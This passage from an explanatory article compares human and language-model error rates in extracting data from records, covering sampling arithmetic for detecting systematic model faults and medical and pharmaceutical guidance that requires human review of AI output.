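People also make mistakes with records, at rates that depend on the task. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The last column shows the results of the 40-field calculation for their figures, assuming independent errors.

| Method | Wrong values | Records fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting values from medical records | 6.57% | 7% |
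| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 74% |
| One person typing in the data | 0.29% | 89% |
| Two people typing in the data separately | 0.14% | 95% |

A model that turns a clinic letter into a record is extracting data, so 6.57% is a fairer comparison than the much lower error rates for typing. The comparison is still rough, because the rates for extraction ranged from 0.7% to 28% and researchers counted errors in different ways.

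*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) directly compared two ways of extracting data during six reviews of medical research. When people checked data extracted by older Claude models, 9.0% of the 9,341 items were wrong, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and missed items were the most frequent kind of error with both methods. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This is good evidence for using a model with a human checker, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked alone.

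Lower error rates strengthen the case for relying on models. The main argument against relying on them is that a model can repeat the same plausible mistake in thousands of records, while a tired clerk might misread one refund. GPT-5.5, for example, used a faulty formula that gave wrong results for every tax return with a refund.

A systematic fault is easier to find because it repeats. If it affects 1% of records, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected record, and a single correction may then fix them all. The same sample has only a 3% chance of including an error that affects one record in 10,000. Sampling is therefore a good way to find systematic faults, but finding rare and dangerous slips requires checking every record. A new sample makes sense whenever the model, its reasoning effort or the document layout changes, since each can change the errors.

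### What official guidance requires

Official guidance in medicine generally requires a person to check the result. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. In *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that drafts notes from conversations with patients, NHS England tells health organisations to have users review and approve the output before any further action, and to keep auditing clinical documentation. Its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* adds that users are responsible for making sure the patient's record remains correct.

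A reviewer is more likely to notice a wrong value if the screen shows the source passage next to each value and puts fields that failed an automatic check at the top.

The European Union's 2025 draft of Annex 22, a stricter rule for medicines manufacturing, excluded language models from critical uses. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing that exclusion. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that even without the exclusion, manufacturers would have to prove that their test data are independent of the model's training data. They can't easily do this because they don't know what a language model's training data contain.
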